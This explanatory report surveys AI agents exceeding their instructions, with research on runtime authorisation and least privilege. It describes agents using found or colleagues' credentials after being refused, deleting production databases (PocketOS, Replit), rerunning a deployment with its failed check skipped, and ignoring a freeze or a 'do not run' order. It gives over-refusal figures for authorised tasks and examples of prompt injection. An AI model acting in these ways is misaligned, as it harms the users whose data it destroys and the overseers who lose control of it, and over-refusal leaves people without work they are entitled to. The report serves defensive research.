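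Revoking permissions by hand is far easier to build. Claude Code can list every stored rule with the file it comes from, and when a user deletes one, the change applies from the next tool call. But someone has to think of checking the list, and nothing prompts them to when a permission is unneeded. Anthropic's automated reviewer partly addresses this by suspending the broadest allow rules, such as those for Python, while it is running, but they apply again as soon as the user changes mode.

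### When the facts change after the approval

Even a narrow, recent permission can be out of date by the time the agent uses it. This gap between time of check and time of use is a known problem with stored credentials, and it also affects agents that do their own checking. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes agents that check a file or a web page and then act on their old copy after the original has changed.

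*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an insurance example. A claims agent that may approve payouts below 5,000 dollars without senior review approves one for 4,800 dollars. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at 7,200 dollars, which requires a senior reviewer. The approval was correct when the agent gave it, and a payment system that only checks whether an approval is on file will still accept it.

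Comparing the amount with the limit again just before payment would catch this, as Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge. Their second example is harder to catch. A senior underwriter reviews three exceptions to the company's guidelines on a commercial property and approves the policy. An inspector then reports a fourth. No amount has crossed a limit, and the underwriter had the authority to approve the policy, but she had reviewed only three of the four exceptions.

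One remedy ties each approval to the facts it was based on. When the controller permits an action, it stores every input to the decision, including the amount, the policy version and the approver's authority. New facts go into a log. If one of them changes a stored input, the controller marks the permission stale, and it stays stale even if the old value later returns. Unrelated events do not affect the permission. Immediately before the action, the component that holds the credentials checks with the controller that the permission is still current, and no new fact may enter the log between that check and the action.

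The test compared the design with a system that checks approval only once, using 42 scripted cases. In 15 of them, later facts invalidated an approval. The new controller held 14 of the affected actions before they were sent. In the fifteenth case, the facts changed after the action was sent but before it took effect, so the controller had to arrange compensation. The new controller also made more work for people, sending them 14 of 43 proposed actions (32.6%), compared with 5 (11.6%) for the simpler system. It also held one harmless case, in which the amount had changed but stayed within the same limit.

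These counts show that the design works as specified, but its authors wrote the test cases and built the comparison system so that it couldn't recheck. The counts don't show that the design beats an ordinary policy check at the moment of payment.

The outcome also depends on which changes the controller treats as relevant. When it treated every change in a case as relevant, five test cases full of irrelevant events produced 74 repeat decisions and five needless cancellations. Recording only the relevant inputs produced none of either. But if somebody forgets to list a relevant input, the controller will let a stale approval through without warning.

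The agent's authority, like the facts, can change between approval and execution. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent whose order is approved under version 41 of its authority and then waits in a queue. New evidence then leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit and update the version to 42. A worker that treats the queued order as approved will send it. If the last component before the market compares version numbers, it rejects the order and requires a full new decision. Comparing one number is much simpler than comparing a set of stored facts, but the number changes only when the agent's overall authority does. Shajari therefore allows a second version number for conditions attached to a particular action. He tested the scheme in one trading set-up with a simulated broker.

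A less demanding approach is to change how the agent itself works. *Mind the Gap* (2025) has a model rewrite the user's request so that the agent either checks and acts in one step or confirms the facts immediately before acting. According to the *Balkanization* review, combining this with monitoring for changes and merging separate tools into one reduced the share of runs with the flaw from 12% to 8% on a 66-task benchmark, a useful improvement that still left two thirds of the flawed runs.

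### Credentials the agent finds

The restrictions in the previous section hold only if the agent cannot obtain another identity. An agent that reads a file containing an administrator's key has the administrator's access, even if its own role forbids that access.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for Model Context Protocol servers, of which 2,117 still worked. The survey could not count secrets on private machines, which are the ones a coding agent is most likely to come across. According to the paper, secrets in configuration files are dangerous because the agent and any program it starts can read them, they work from anywhere, and they usually give far more access than the task needs.

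Agents often start looking for further access after a refusal. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small open-weight models access to databases under restricted accounts and planted a superuser's credential in an application table. The models used the credential in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. The total is low mainly because they seldom came across the credential. Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials where the model saw it, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34.

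Kaya and colleagues made this count after the fact. In the one task they had designed to test the behaviour, no model found the credential in 288 trials, but in 127 of those trials the models tried unsuccessfully to guess the names of administrator accounts.

Larger models do this too, at least occasionally. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions and had another model continue them, simulating both the user and the computer. In one continuation, the user asks for a code change to be uploaded, the service rejects the agent's own credential, and a named colleague's valid credential is in a nearby file. The three models tested used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, with DeepSeek V4 Pro using it most often.

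Lim and Neo also relay a report from OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, although the user had only asked it to keep the job alive. Agents have already caused damage outside tests by using credentials they found. For example, an agent at the company PocketOS used a token from an unrelated file to delete a production database.

An agent whose login fails may treat searching for another credential as ordinary problem-solving, since a developer might do the same. But the developer would know that a colleague's key is not theirs to use. A key in a file doesn't indicate who may use it, and it works for anyone who sends it. The surest protection is to keep readable keys out of the agent's reach, for instance by having the harness attach the key at dispatch, as it does for the refund tool. This is inconvenient on a developer's machine, where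 many ordinary programs read their keys from files.

### Access the agent creates

Agents also create new access as a legitimate part of their work. A single approved call can return an API key, open an account, rent a server or start another agent. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, point out that the usual checks cover the purchase but not what it delivers. In their example, a task allows an agent to spend 20 dollars on one isolated, read-only server. The price, order and receipt are all correct, but the server comes with an administrator's credential, so the agent can do far more than before while staying within its budget.

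A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from acquiring free resources. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that signs up for four free workers under four different names when the rules allow it only one. A refund may not undo an acquisition either, because the credential may still work after the money is returned.

Anthropic reports an incident inside the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. An automated reviewer blocked the attempt.

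Cloud providers already guard against part of this. Amazon's service separates the permission to start a server from the permission to give that server a particular role, and Google's has a comparable rule. Zhu and Wang want the same separation for everything an agent acquires. In their design, a new key or account first goes into a vault that the agent cannot open. A second component queries the provider to find out what the resource can actually do. A third compares the result with the limits for the task and with everything the agent has already acquired. If the resource passes, the agent receives a handle that works only through the broker, and never the key itself.

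In tests on constructed cases, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further trial that started real containers, both harmless cases completed and none of the 16 unsafe cases launched anything unauthorised. These results depend on strong assumptions: every acquisition must pass through the broker, the provider must supply trustworthy details of what it has delivered, and the system must recognise when several names belong to one person or account. Many services display a raw key on a web page, and Zhu and Wang exclude such services unless a remote gateway can keep the key from the agent. The check also doesn't cover a key already stored in a file, because the agent doesn't acquire that key from a provider.

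### Giving excess access an owner

Most organisations will have some excess access that they cannot remove at once. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* proposes managing this access like any other vulnerability, and describes a field case that shows why this might help. Three developers on one team had switched off their agents' approval prompts because the interruptions slowed them down, and their machines held credentials for the production database. During debugging, two of the agents deleted tables in production. Both were scratch tables that the developers had just made and meant to rebuild, so nothing was lost, and the company didn't classify the deletions as incidents.

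Both events were harmless, and an alert system would have closed them as such. But nothing in the set-up distinguished a scratch table from the customer records, and closing the alerts would not have changed that. Under the proposal, the security team would open a record for the combination of disabled prompts and production access. The record would list the affected agents and credentials, the date somebody first observed the problem, the person responsible for fixing it and the change required. A team could tolerate the risk for a while, but a named person would have to accept it and set a review date.

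To close the record, someone must test every affected machine and confirm that the agent can no longer delete production tables without a separate check. A month without deletions wouldn't be enough, because the same access could cause a different harm on the next task. The suggested fix for this team is read-only access to production by default, with temporary permission for changes and an extra approval before anyone deletes a table.

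This takes staff time and requires an inventory of agents, credentials and settings that few companies are likely to have. The proposal comes from a security company, rests on one anonymised case and includes no test of whether such records reduce harm. A record also doesn't block anything by itself, so the agents can still delete the customer records until the record's owner changes the configuration.

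## What has happened when agents exceeded their instructions

PocketOS, the company whose agent deleted a production database with a token it had found, makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The deletion happened on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. It is unusually well documented because both companies published accounts. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gave his version the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab replied for Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Neither account is neutral, because Crane had already contacted lawyers and Railway wants customers to connect their agents to its service. But the two accounts agree on the main sequence of events.

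### From a routine task to a deleted database

Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway that holds a service's data, when it could have stopped and reported the problem.

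Nobody had asked for a deletion, so a check that compared this plan with the task could have stopped the agent here. The safeguards Crane describes at this point were instructions to the model. One was never to run destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track changes to code, unless the user explicitly requested them. Read literally, that rule didn't cover the deletion, which was not a git command.

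The agent needed a credential to delete the volume, so it searched for one and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he had no idea it could also delete volumes. No check kept the agent from reading the file or limited the token to managing domains.

Crane claims that every Railway token can do anything in the account. Abdelwahab disputes this, noting that Railway also offers tokens for a single workspace or project, and that customers can narrow a project token to one environment. The token in the file covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process made this the easiest choice. But apart from OAuth, the options he lists limit where a token works, and he mentions no limit on which operations it permits. If PocketOS's domains belonged to its production project, as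 seems likely, a token for that project alone might still have been enough to delete the production volume.

The agent then sent Railway one request from the command line, containing the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Cursor requires approval for every terminal command by default, according to an October 2025 version of its security documentation, but users can turn the prompts off. A reply in *Critical incident*, a Cursor forum thread about an agent that deleted a user's Documents folder, explains that destructive commands run without confirmation when the Auto-Run setting is on.

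Crane doesn't mention in his post which setting PocketOS used. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that he watched the agent delete the data and could do nothing. If so, the prompts were probably off, but Crane doesn't describe this in his own account.

An approval prompt might not have been enough to prevent the deletion. The developer would have seen `volumeDelete` and an identifier that doesn't show whether the volume belongs to staging or production. Nobody wanted a deletion, so the operation's name should have been reason enough to refuse. But a developer who did want to delete a staging volume could easily have approved the same command by mistake.

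Railway checked the token, found it valid and deleted the volume at once. Mondaq's legal commentary on the case wrongly calls the request unauthenticated. This error implies that a stricter login would have helped, but the agent already had a working credential.

Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to cancel the deletion. Deletions through its API took effect immediately and required no confirmation, although Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too. The company's documentation already described API deletions as permanent, as a Railway employee told another customer in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April. Railway couldn't have known what task the agent was working on, but it could presumably have checked whether a live service was using the volume.

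The last missing safeguard was separate storage for backups. Railway kept the customer's volume backups in the volume itself, so one request appeared to delete both the data and the backups. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

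### What the early reports got wrong

Railway recovered the data, according to Crane's post of 27 April, which Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces. Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of disasters, and Abdelwahab explains that the agent's request had made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Before the recovery, Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reported that PocketOS could not get all of its recent data back. The lasting harm was therefore a long outage and a lot of manual work, much less than the first headlines implied.

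Reports also disagree on how the agent got its access. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that PocketOS had granted the agent a Railway key, and that the agent misread an instruction to clean up unused resources. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, likewise describes an agent with permission to work with production-level access. Crane's post mentions no clean-up instruction. When critics accused him of giving the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*.

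Railway also says the agent found the token on the user's machine. Crane and Railway blamed each other for much of the rest, so their agreement here makes this the better-supported version.

Many headlines featured the agent's "confession", which it wrote when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume. This is plausible, but a language model asked to explain its own action writes a likely explanation from the conversation so far, which may not match what caused the action. The request itself is much better evidence that the agent deleted something nobody had asked it to delete.

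### Four causes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. Most of its examples come from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour, and some of these are adapted.

The first cause is overeager action, where the agent understands what the user wants but takes a step the user wouldn't approve. In one case from the log, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check. The agent was still pursuing the user's goal, but a failed check is usually a reason to look at the software before releasing it. In another case, an agent prepared to post a script to an outside website to share it for debugging, although the user might have considered the contents confidential.

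An agent also seems to have exceeded its instructions in an earlier deletion. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, which offers an online platform for building software. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent altered the live database and wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reports from his posts. When he questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked after some queries came back empty. That explanation deserves the same caution as the one at PocketOS. The freeze is more informative, because Lemkin had ruled out the action in advance.

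In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for one that only the tests use. The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 confused a production database with a test one in July 2026 and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. In a case from Anthropic's log, a user typed "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name on a shared cluster, without confirming that it belonged to that user.

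The third cause is prompt injection, which Anthropic illustrates with a file containing an instruction to send the project's stored secrets to a web address "for validation". The example is hypothetical, and none of the incidents Anthropic describes from its log began with an injection. This doesn't show that injections are rare elsewhere, since the log covers Anthropic's own staff and an attacker would have to reach the material they work with.

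The fourth explanation is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote at the time of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not see this in practice, but it was judging its own products and has released newer models since. Nothing in the PocketOS case requires this explanation, although a misaligned model could have sent the same request to delete the database.

The causes can overlap. At PocketOS, the agent was overeager in using the token and choosing to delete a volume, and it probably also made an honest mistake about which volume it was deleting. The table sorts the cases by most likely cause and lists the information that should have stopped each action.

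| Case | What the agent did | Likely cause | What should have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deleted a production volume | Overeager action and honest mistake | Nobody had requested a deletion, and the volume held live data |
| Replit | Changed a live database | Overeager action | The user had declared a freeze |
| Supabase | Destroyed a production database | Honest mistake | The database was not the test copy |
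| Deployment at Anthropic | Retried a deployment without its check | Overeager action | The check had failed |
| Cancelled job at Anthropic | Tried to delete the job with the closest name | Honest mistake | Nobody had confirmed whose job it was |

(Supabase is the company that hosted the database in the July 2026 case.)

### The same missing decision

In each of these cases, the agent could act on its own choice without an independent check on whether that particular action was allowed. Anthropic and Mellafe Zuvic both treat blocking the action as the defence, whatever led the agent to attempt it. For example, a check that refused unrequested deletions would have stopped the PocketOS agent even if a stranger had planted the instruction.

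The deployment case differs slightly because it did include a check. The check worked the first time, but the agent could switch it off, so it was no more binding than advice. Lemkin's freeze was no more binding, because it was only a decision by the user, and apparently no component blocked the agent when it tried to change the database.

Crane describes another case, from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. By his account, a member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit agents to reading until the user approves a plan. Enforced checks can evidently fail too, but developers can find and fix such bugs, whereas they cannot make an instruction in a prompt binding on the model.

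The information a check needs varies by case. At PocketOS, the original task would have been enough, because it didn't require deleting anything. In the cancelled-job case, the user had asked for a cancellation, so the check would also have needed a record of who owned each job. If a developer asks an agent to reset the test database and the agent connects to production by mistake, the reset matches the request but the address is wrong, so the check needs a record of which address belongs to which database.

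Vague requests are even harder to check. Another user in Anthropic's log asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, so a check would have had to stop the agent until the user explained which branches they meant.

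### The dispute over blame

The case against the model is that it had been instructed not to do destructive things unasked and its task required no deletion, yet it deleted a volume with a credential meant for something else. Abdelwahab stresses that the agent decided by itself that deletion was a reasonable step. He adds that an agent often can't tell production from staging when a programming interface treats them alike, though people can. Crane anticipated the reply that he should have bought a better model, and pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 was the flagship.

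Crane nevertheless placed more of the blame on Railway, calling its failures "arguably worse than Cursor's" because they affected every customer with production data there. He objected to the broad token, the lack of confirmation and the location of the backups. Several commentators agreed that blaming the model was a mistake. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security calls the deletion an access-control failure. A Mondaq article argues that any employee or contractor with the same access could have done the same damage. The Daily WTF, a site about software disasters, treats the poorly supervised agent as one of many causes.

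These commentators are right about the size of the loss. With backups stored elsewhere or a 48-hour delay on deletion, the agent's mistake would have disrupted PocketOS for about an hour. The comparison with a contractor is less convincing, because a contractor who hit a login error could do the same, but most would expect to lose the contract for it. Railway designed its interface for engineers and for scripts that repeat fixed steps, and a script does not search for a different credential when its own fails. The token in the file was already a risk, and the agent used it to delete the database.

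Some proposed remedies would not have prevented this deletion either. Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point, whom ITPro also quotes, wants each agent to have its own account with the least access it needs. This is sensible, but it wouldn't have helped PocketOS while the agent could still reach the domain token. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) presents a new version of Prisma, a database tool, that has no reset command for an agent to misuse. This removes one way to delete data, but the PocketOS agent used another, deleting the storage underneath the database.

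Railway recommends its own Model Context Protocol server, where the user chooses which projects the agent can reach and no token is stored on disk. Because the server offers only predefined tools, Abdelwahab concludes that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". This confuses limiting an agent's tools with authorising its actions at runtime. If one of the tools deletes volumes and the user has granted access to a production project, the agent can still delete the wrong volume. Railway's chat assistant handles this better because it holds destructive operations until the user has reviewed them.

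It is possible to hold the model responsible for a bad choice and still think that PocketOS and Railway should have planned for one. Customers can't retrain the model, and they can't tell beforehand which task will lead it astray. They can move a token or keep a second copy of the data this afternoon. The strongest reason to put the controls outside the model is therefore practical, and it would hold even if the model deserved all of the blame. (When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement on the case from either Cursor or Anthropic.)

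### How often this happens

Nobody can estimate the rate of such incidents from these cases, because there is no published count of comparable tasks that agents completed without harm. The known cases are also a skewed sample. People are more likely to report a lost database than a destructive command they stopped in time. A deletion is much easier to notice than a confidential file sent to the wrong person, even though the misdirected file may cause more harm than, for example, an emptied test table.

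Similar reports keep appearing. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) covers Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who was updating a website with Claude Code. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. Such stories may be multiplying because agents have become more careless, because more people use them, or because editors have learned that readers click on the stories. The reports alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

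Public incident databases inherit the same problems. The text in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is AI-generated. It attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task and lists significant data loss without mentioning the recovery. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* describes the same event and includes the recovery. Adding up the entries in both databases would count PocketOS twice.

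Totals also depend on what counts as an agent incident. Information Age lists a March 2026 security breach at Meta, triggered by an internal agent, among cases of agents behaving unexpectedly. ITPro attributes the same breach to human error, because an engineer followed the agent's advice and took the harmful step himself. The breach would therefore count as a case of bad advice but not as an unauthorised tool call.

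Companies that sell agents or security software hold better records, but what they publish is mostly useful as a lead. Anthropic assembled 52 real overeager actions from its employees' sessions to test a safeguard. These show that the behaviour recurs, but Anthropic didn't report how many sessions it had searched, so we can't calculate a rate. Rose told ITPro that many more incidents are unfolding quietly in companies around the world, and he may well be right, but he gave no count. Rubrik, another security company, surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, and Information Age reports that 86% expected agents to outpace their organisation's guardrails within a year. That figure measures worry, which could change even if agents' behaviour didn't.

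## Whether models stay within what they were asked to do

Researchers can measure how often agents exceed their instructions by giving many models the same tasks, which published incidents can't show. The results matter because, when no check runs before a tool call, only the model's own judgement can stop an unwanted action.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to tidy away the generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the Trash is a fair reading of the request, because the user has 30 days to get it back. Deleting it permanently is harder to justify, although the agent has the means to do either. The model has to work out what the request covers and notice that permanent deletion goes further. It also has to prefer the weaker tool when both would do the job, and ask when it can't tell what the user wants. A model may be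 good at only some of these things.

### Choosing the weaker tool

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether models pick tools with more access than a task needs. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios. Each gives the model a task and six tools that could each complete it, three with narrow access and three with broad access. For example, an agent answering a question about a calendar might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that opens the whole workspace, including email and files. Two language models and then two human reviewers checked that the narrow tools were sufficient. One of those language models, GPT-5.2, was also tested on the benchmark.

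The narrow tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The model has five turns, and it fails the scenario if it uses a broad tool before it has tried every narrow one. Six of the eleven models failed more than 30% of the scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, failed 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed fewer than 10%.

GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after one narrow tool failed and in 35 after two failed. The scoring is strict, since a person who had seen two tools fail might also skip the third. But a lost connection gives no reason to think that more access would help.

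Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its use of broad tools. Yang, Bu and colleagues applied one such method to two small models. It cut the harm score of Ministral-8B from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the model's use of broad tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. These results are understandable, because the user's request in these scenarios is harmless and there is nothing to refuse.

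A model may also choose badly because it can't see how much access each option involves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The agent needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can reach. Its tool interface rarely shows the implications of this extra access.

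Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models and added each tool's privilege level to its description. Models then chose broad tools less often, by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the switch to broad tools until the narrow ones had failed. Telling models to use the least privilege helped further, but even in the best case the model completed only 51.1% of scenarios without a broad tool, up from 18.8%.

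Working out all the access a task will need is harder than choosing between six tools. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder job with AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic command-line tasks. For each task, the model writes a policy listing which files the agent may read, change or run. Human reviewers labelled the correct permissions, and programs tested whether the task still worked under the policy and whether an attack would succeed.

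Frontier models often wrote policies that left out permissions the task required and also granted access to sensitive files it didn't need. Making the models more cautious or more permissive would therefore fix one error and worsen the other. More time to reason only made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake. Yan and colleagues got better results by having the model first simulate the task to list everything it might touch, then question each entry. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and made attacks less successful on every model tested.

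Sometimes there is no single right permission grant for a model to choose. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) analyses the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For roughly 30 to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's online services, any of several minimal grants is enough, and each allows different operations. For Google, the figure is 3.2%. Ranking grants from low to high can hide such differences. Microsoft's own scale puts a grant that reaches 355 endpoints, the addresses where a service accepts requests, on the same level as one that reaches 11.

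### Looking risky and being forbidden

A model that refused everything would never exceed its instructions, so a test also has to count the work it wrongly declines. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) groups its tasks into families of four that share the same tools and workflow. One task is plainly harmless and one is plainly harmful. The other two are more informative, because one looks risky but the agent is authorised to do it, and the other looks routine but the agent is not. For the shop's refund agent, the risky-looking task might be a 10,000-dollar refund that the shop owes, and the routine-looking one a 40-dollar refund to a stranger's account. The agent may learn which task it has only after opening the order.

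The evaluation covered 1,000 task families, 4,000 tasks in all, across 14 models and three harnesses. A language model simulated the tools, and automatic judges then checked every call and its effects. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Completed risky-looking, authorised tasks | Acted safely on routine-looking, unauthorised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
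| GPT-5.5 in the OpenClaw harness | 36.6% | 99.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The best models almost never took the unauthorised action, but they failed most of the authorised tasks that looked risky. Yang, Mi and colleagues conclude that current safety training largely makes models more cautious in general. The two versions of Qwen3.8-27B fit this conclusion, as the "Uncensored" one completed far more of the permitted work but was much less safe on the forbidden work. The trade-off between safety and completing permitted work isn't fixed, though. Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as many of the risky-looking tasks. GPT-5.5 also completed more permitted work, without becoming less safe, when it ran in OpenClaw, which pushes a model to keep using tools until it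 finishes.

Adding a small model that revises the agent's reasoning just before each action also raised scores by an average of 18.2 points on authorised work and 5.4 points on safety across ten configurations.

The exact percentages should be read with some caution. Human reviewers and the automatic judges gave helpfulness scores within one point of each other in 91% of comparisons, but the scale has only four points, so a one-point difference can turn a pass into a fail. The researchers also designed the tasks to be confusing, and nobody knows what share of an agent's ordinary work resembles them. Still, a shop whose agent declined most of its large but legitimate refunds would soon look for a model more willing to issue them, or for a prompt that made the current model do so.

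### Asking before acting

Pochampally wrote 156 short scenarios to test when models ask before taking an action that may be out of scope. Each scenario gives an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model chooses to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. Most scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature, such as whether the user asked for the action or could undo it. Each of ten models judged every scenario five times, and three computer-science students labelled the scenarios for comparison.

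The models' decisions depended most on whether the user had asked for the action. In one pair of cases, the agent considers moving a meeting after the user either told it to or only asked for a list of calendar conflicts. Across such pairs, every model was 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to act when the user hadn't requested the action. The models were stricter here than the students, whose votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%. Whether others would see the result made almost no difference to the models' decisions.

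Agreement with the students ranged from 50.6% for GPT-OSS-20B to 73.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. This score is a poor guide to judgement. A simple rule that looks for risky keywords, which Pochampally wrote after seeing the scenarios, agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. Yet its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, so its decisions mostly didn't depend on the one fact that mattered. Equivalent versions of the question changed how often GPT-OSS-20B chose to act by up to 52.5 points, but changed Claude Opus 4.8's rate by only 4.2.

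The most worrying result is that every model asked the user less often when doing a task itself than when judging a proposed action. Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and a way to ask the user questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had agreed most closely with the students, asked in 47.5% of its judgements but in only 4.2% of the tasks.

The cause of this drop is unclear because the two set-ups differ in several ways. In the second, the model had to come up with its own action, and nobody mentioned permission. A model that picks a milder action may also have less to ask about, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean an equal rise in unauthorised actions. But it does mean that a model's answers about what it would do are weak evidence of what it will do when it has tools.

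Asking is useful when the question is simple. After a plain "yes", the models went ahead in 117 of 120 cases. When the question offered an alternative or combined a request for permission with a request for information, a "yes" often left it unclear what the user had agreed to.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* turned 44 real cases of overreach into 286 tasks, Pochampally reports, and agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. Here too, they did so less often when they asked first. They overstepped more often under ordinary work pressure than under prompt injection, which fits the incidents in Anthropic's log.

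### When a stranger supplies the instruction

Prompt injection remains a harder test for some models because someone is actively trying to mislead them. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a comparison of 27 models that read planted text requesting an unauthorised call and presenting it as a necessary step in the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the call in 60.3% of trials, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models.

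These attempts took place in a sandbox, and no real money or data left it. A deployed agent's service might refuse the same call, and the test doesn't measure how often attackers reach an agent in the first place. The averages have no confidence interval and hide wide differences between models. The cheaper models gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air made the attempt every time, the flagship gemini-3.1-pro-preview never did, and both groups included models with high rates. Mellafe Zuvic grouped the models himself, assuming that companies use cheaper ones for high-volume work. If they do, the agents that handle the most tickets are the easiest to mislead.

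The wording of the attack also mattered. Mistral-large complied in 2.7% of trials when the planted text made a crude demand, and in 45.9% when the text tied the demand to the task. An operator who sees an agent resist a few obvious attacks has therefore learned little about how it will respond to subtler ones.

### Rules in the system prompt

Operators often write limits into the system prompt, the text that a harness places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. A shop might write, "Never refund more than 100 dollars without approval." The model receives this rule along with the employee's request, the customer's ticket and the results of earlier calls, and all of it influences the next output. The rule makes a 400-dollar refund less likely, but if the model proposes one anyway, the harness doesn't check the call against the rule before running it. The instructions that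 the PocketOS agent didn't follow had the same weakness.

Such rules can still help a lot. When Pochampally gave three models a written policy that settled each case, they decided correctly at least 97% of the time, and all their errors were unnecessary questions. *Overeager Coding Agents*, which tests whether agents do more than a harmless request calls for, warns that such conditions measure something easier, because when the prompt spells out what the agent may do, the agent matches its actions against the wording and no longer has to infer the limits. Operators should write explicit rules where they can, but they can't write one for every request in advance.

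A rule can also lose influence during a task. Yang, Bu and colleagues told models to prefer tools with minimal access and to try others at the same level before using any with broader access. The models then used broad tools less, but the effect weakened as the narrow ones kept failing. Models can also give different answers to the same scenario, whereas code that compares 400 with 100 gives the same answer every time. In DelegationBench, the least consistent model gave the same answer all five times in only 52.6% of scenarios.

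A stranger's text can undermine a rule in the prompt because the model reads both, but it can't change a list of approved accounts that the operator stores where the model has no access. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of such a list should come from the model, even indirectly. If the model drew up the list after reading an attacker's ticket, the attacker's account could end up on it.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) likewise argues that explicit constraints should determine a coding agent's authority, regardless of what someone has persuaded the model to do. It adds that researchers haven't tested such designs in software repositories. Repositories are a difficult setting because their documentation often contains legitimate commands, so an agent can't treat every command it reads as an attack.

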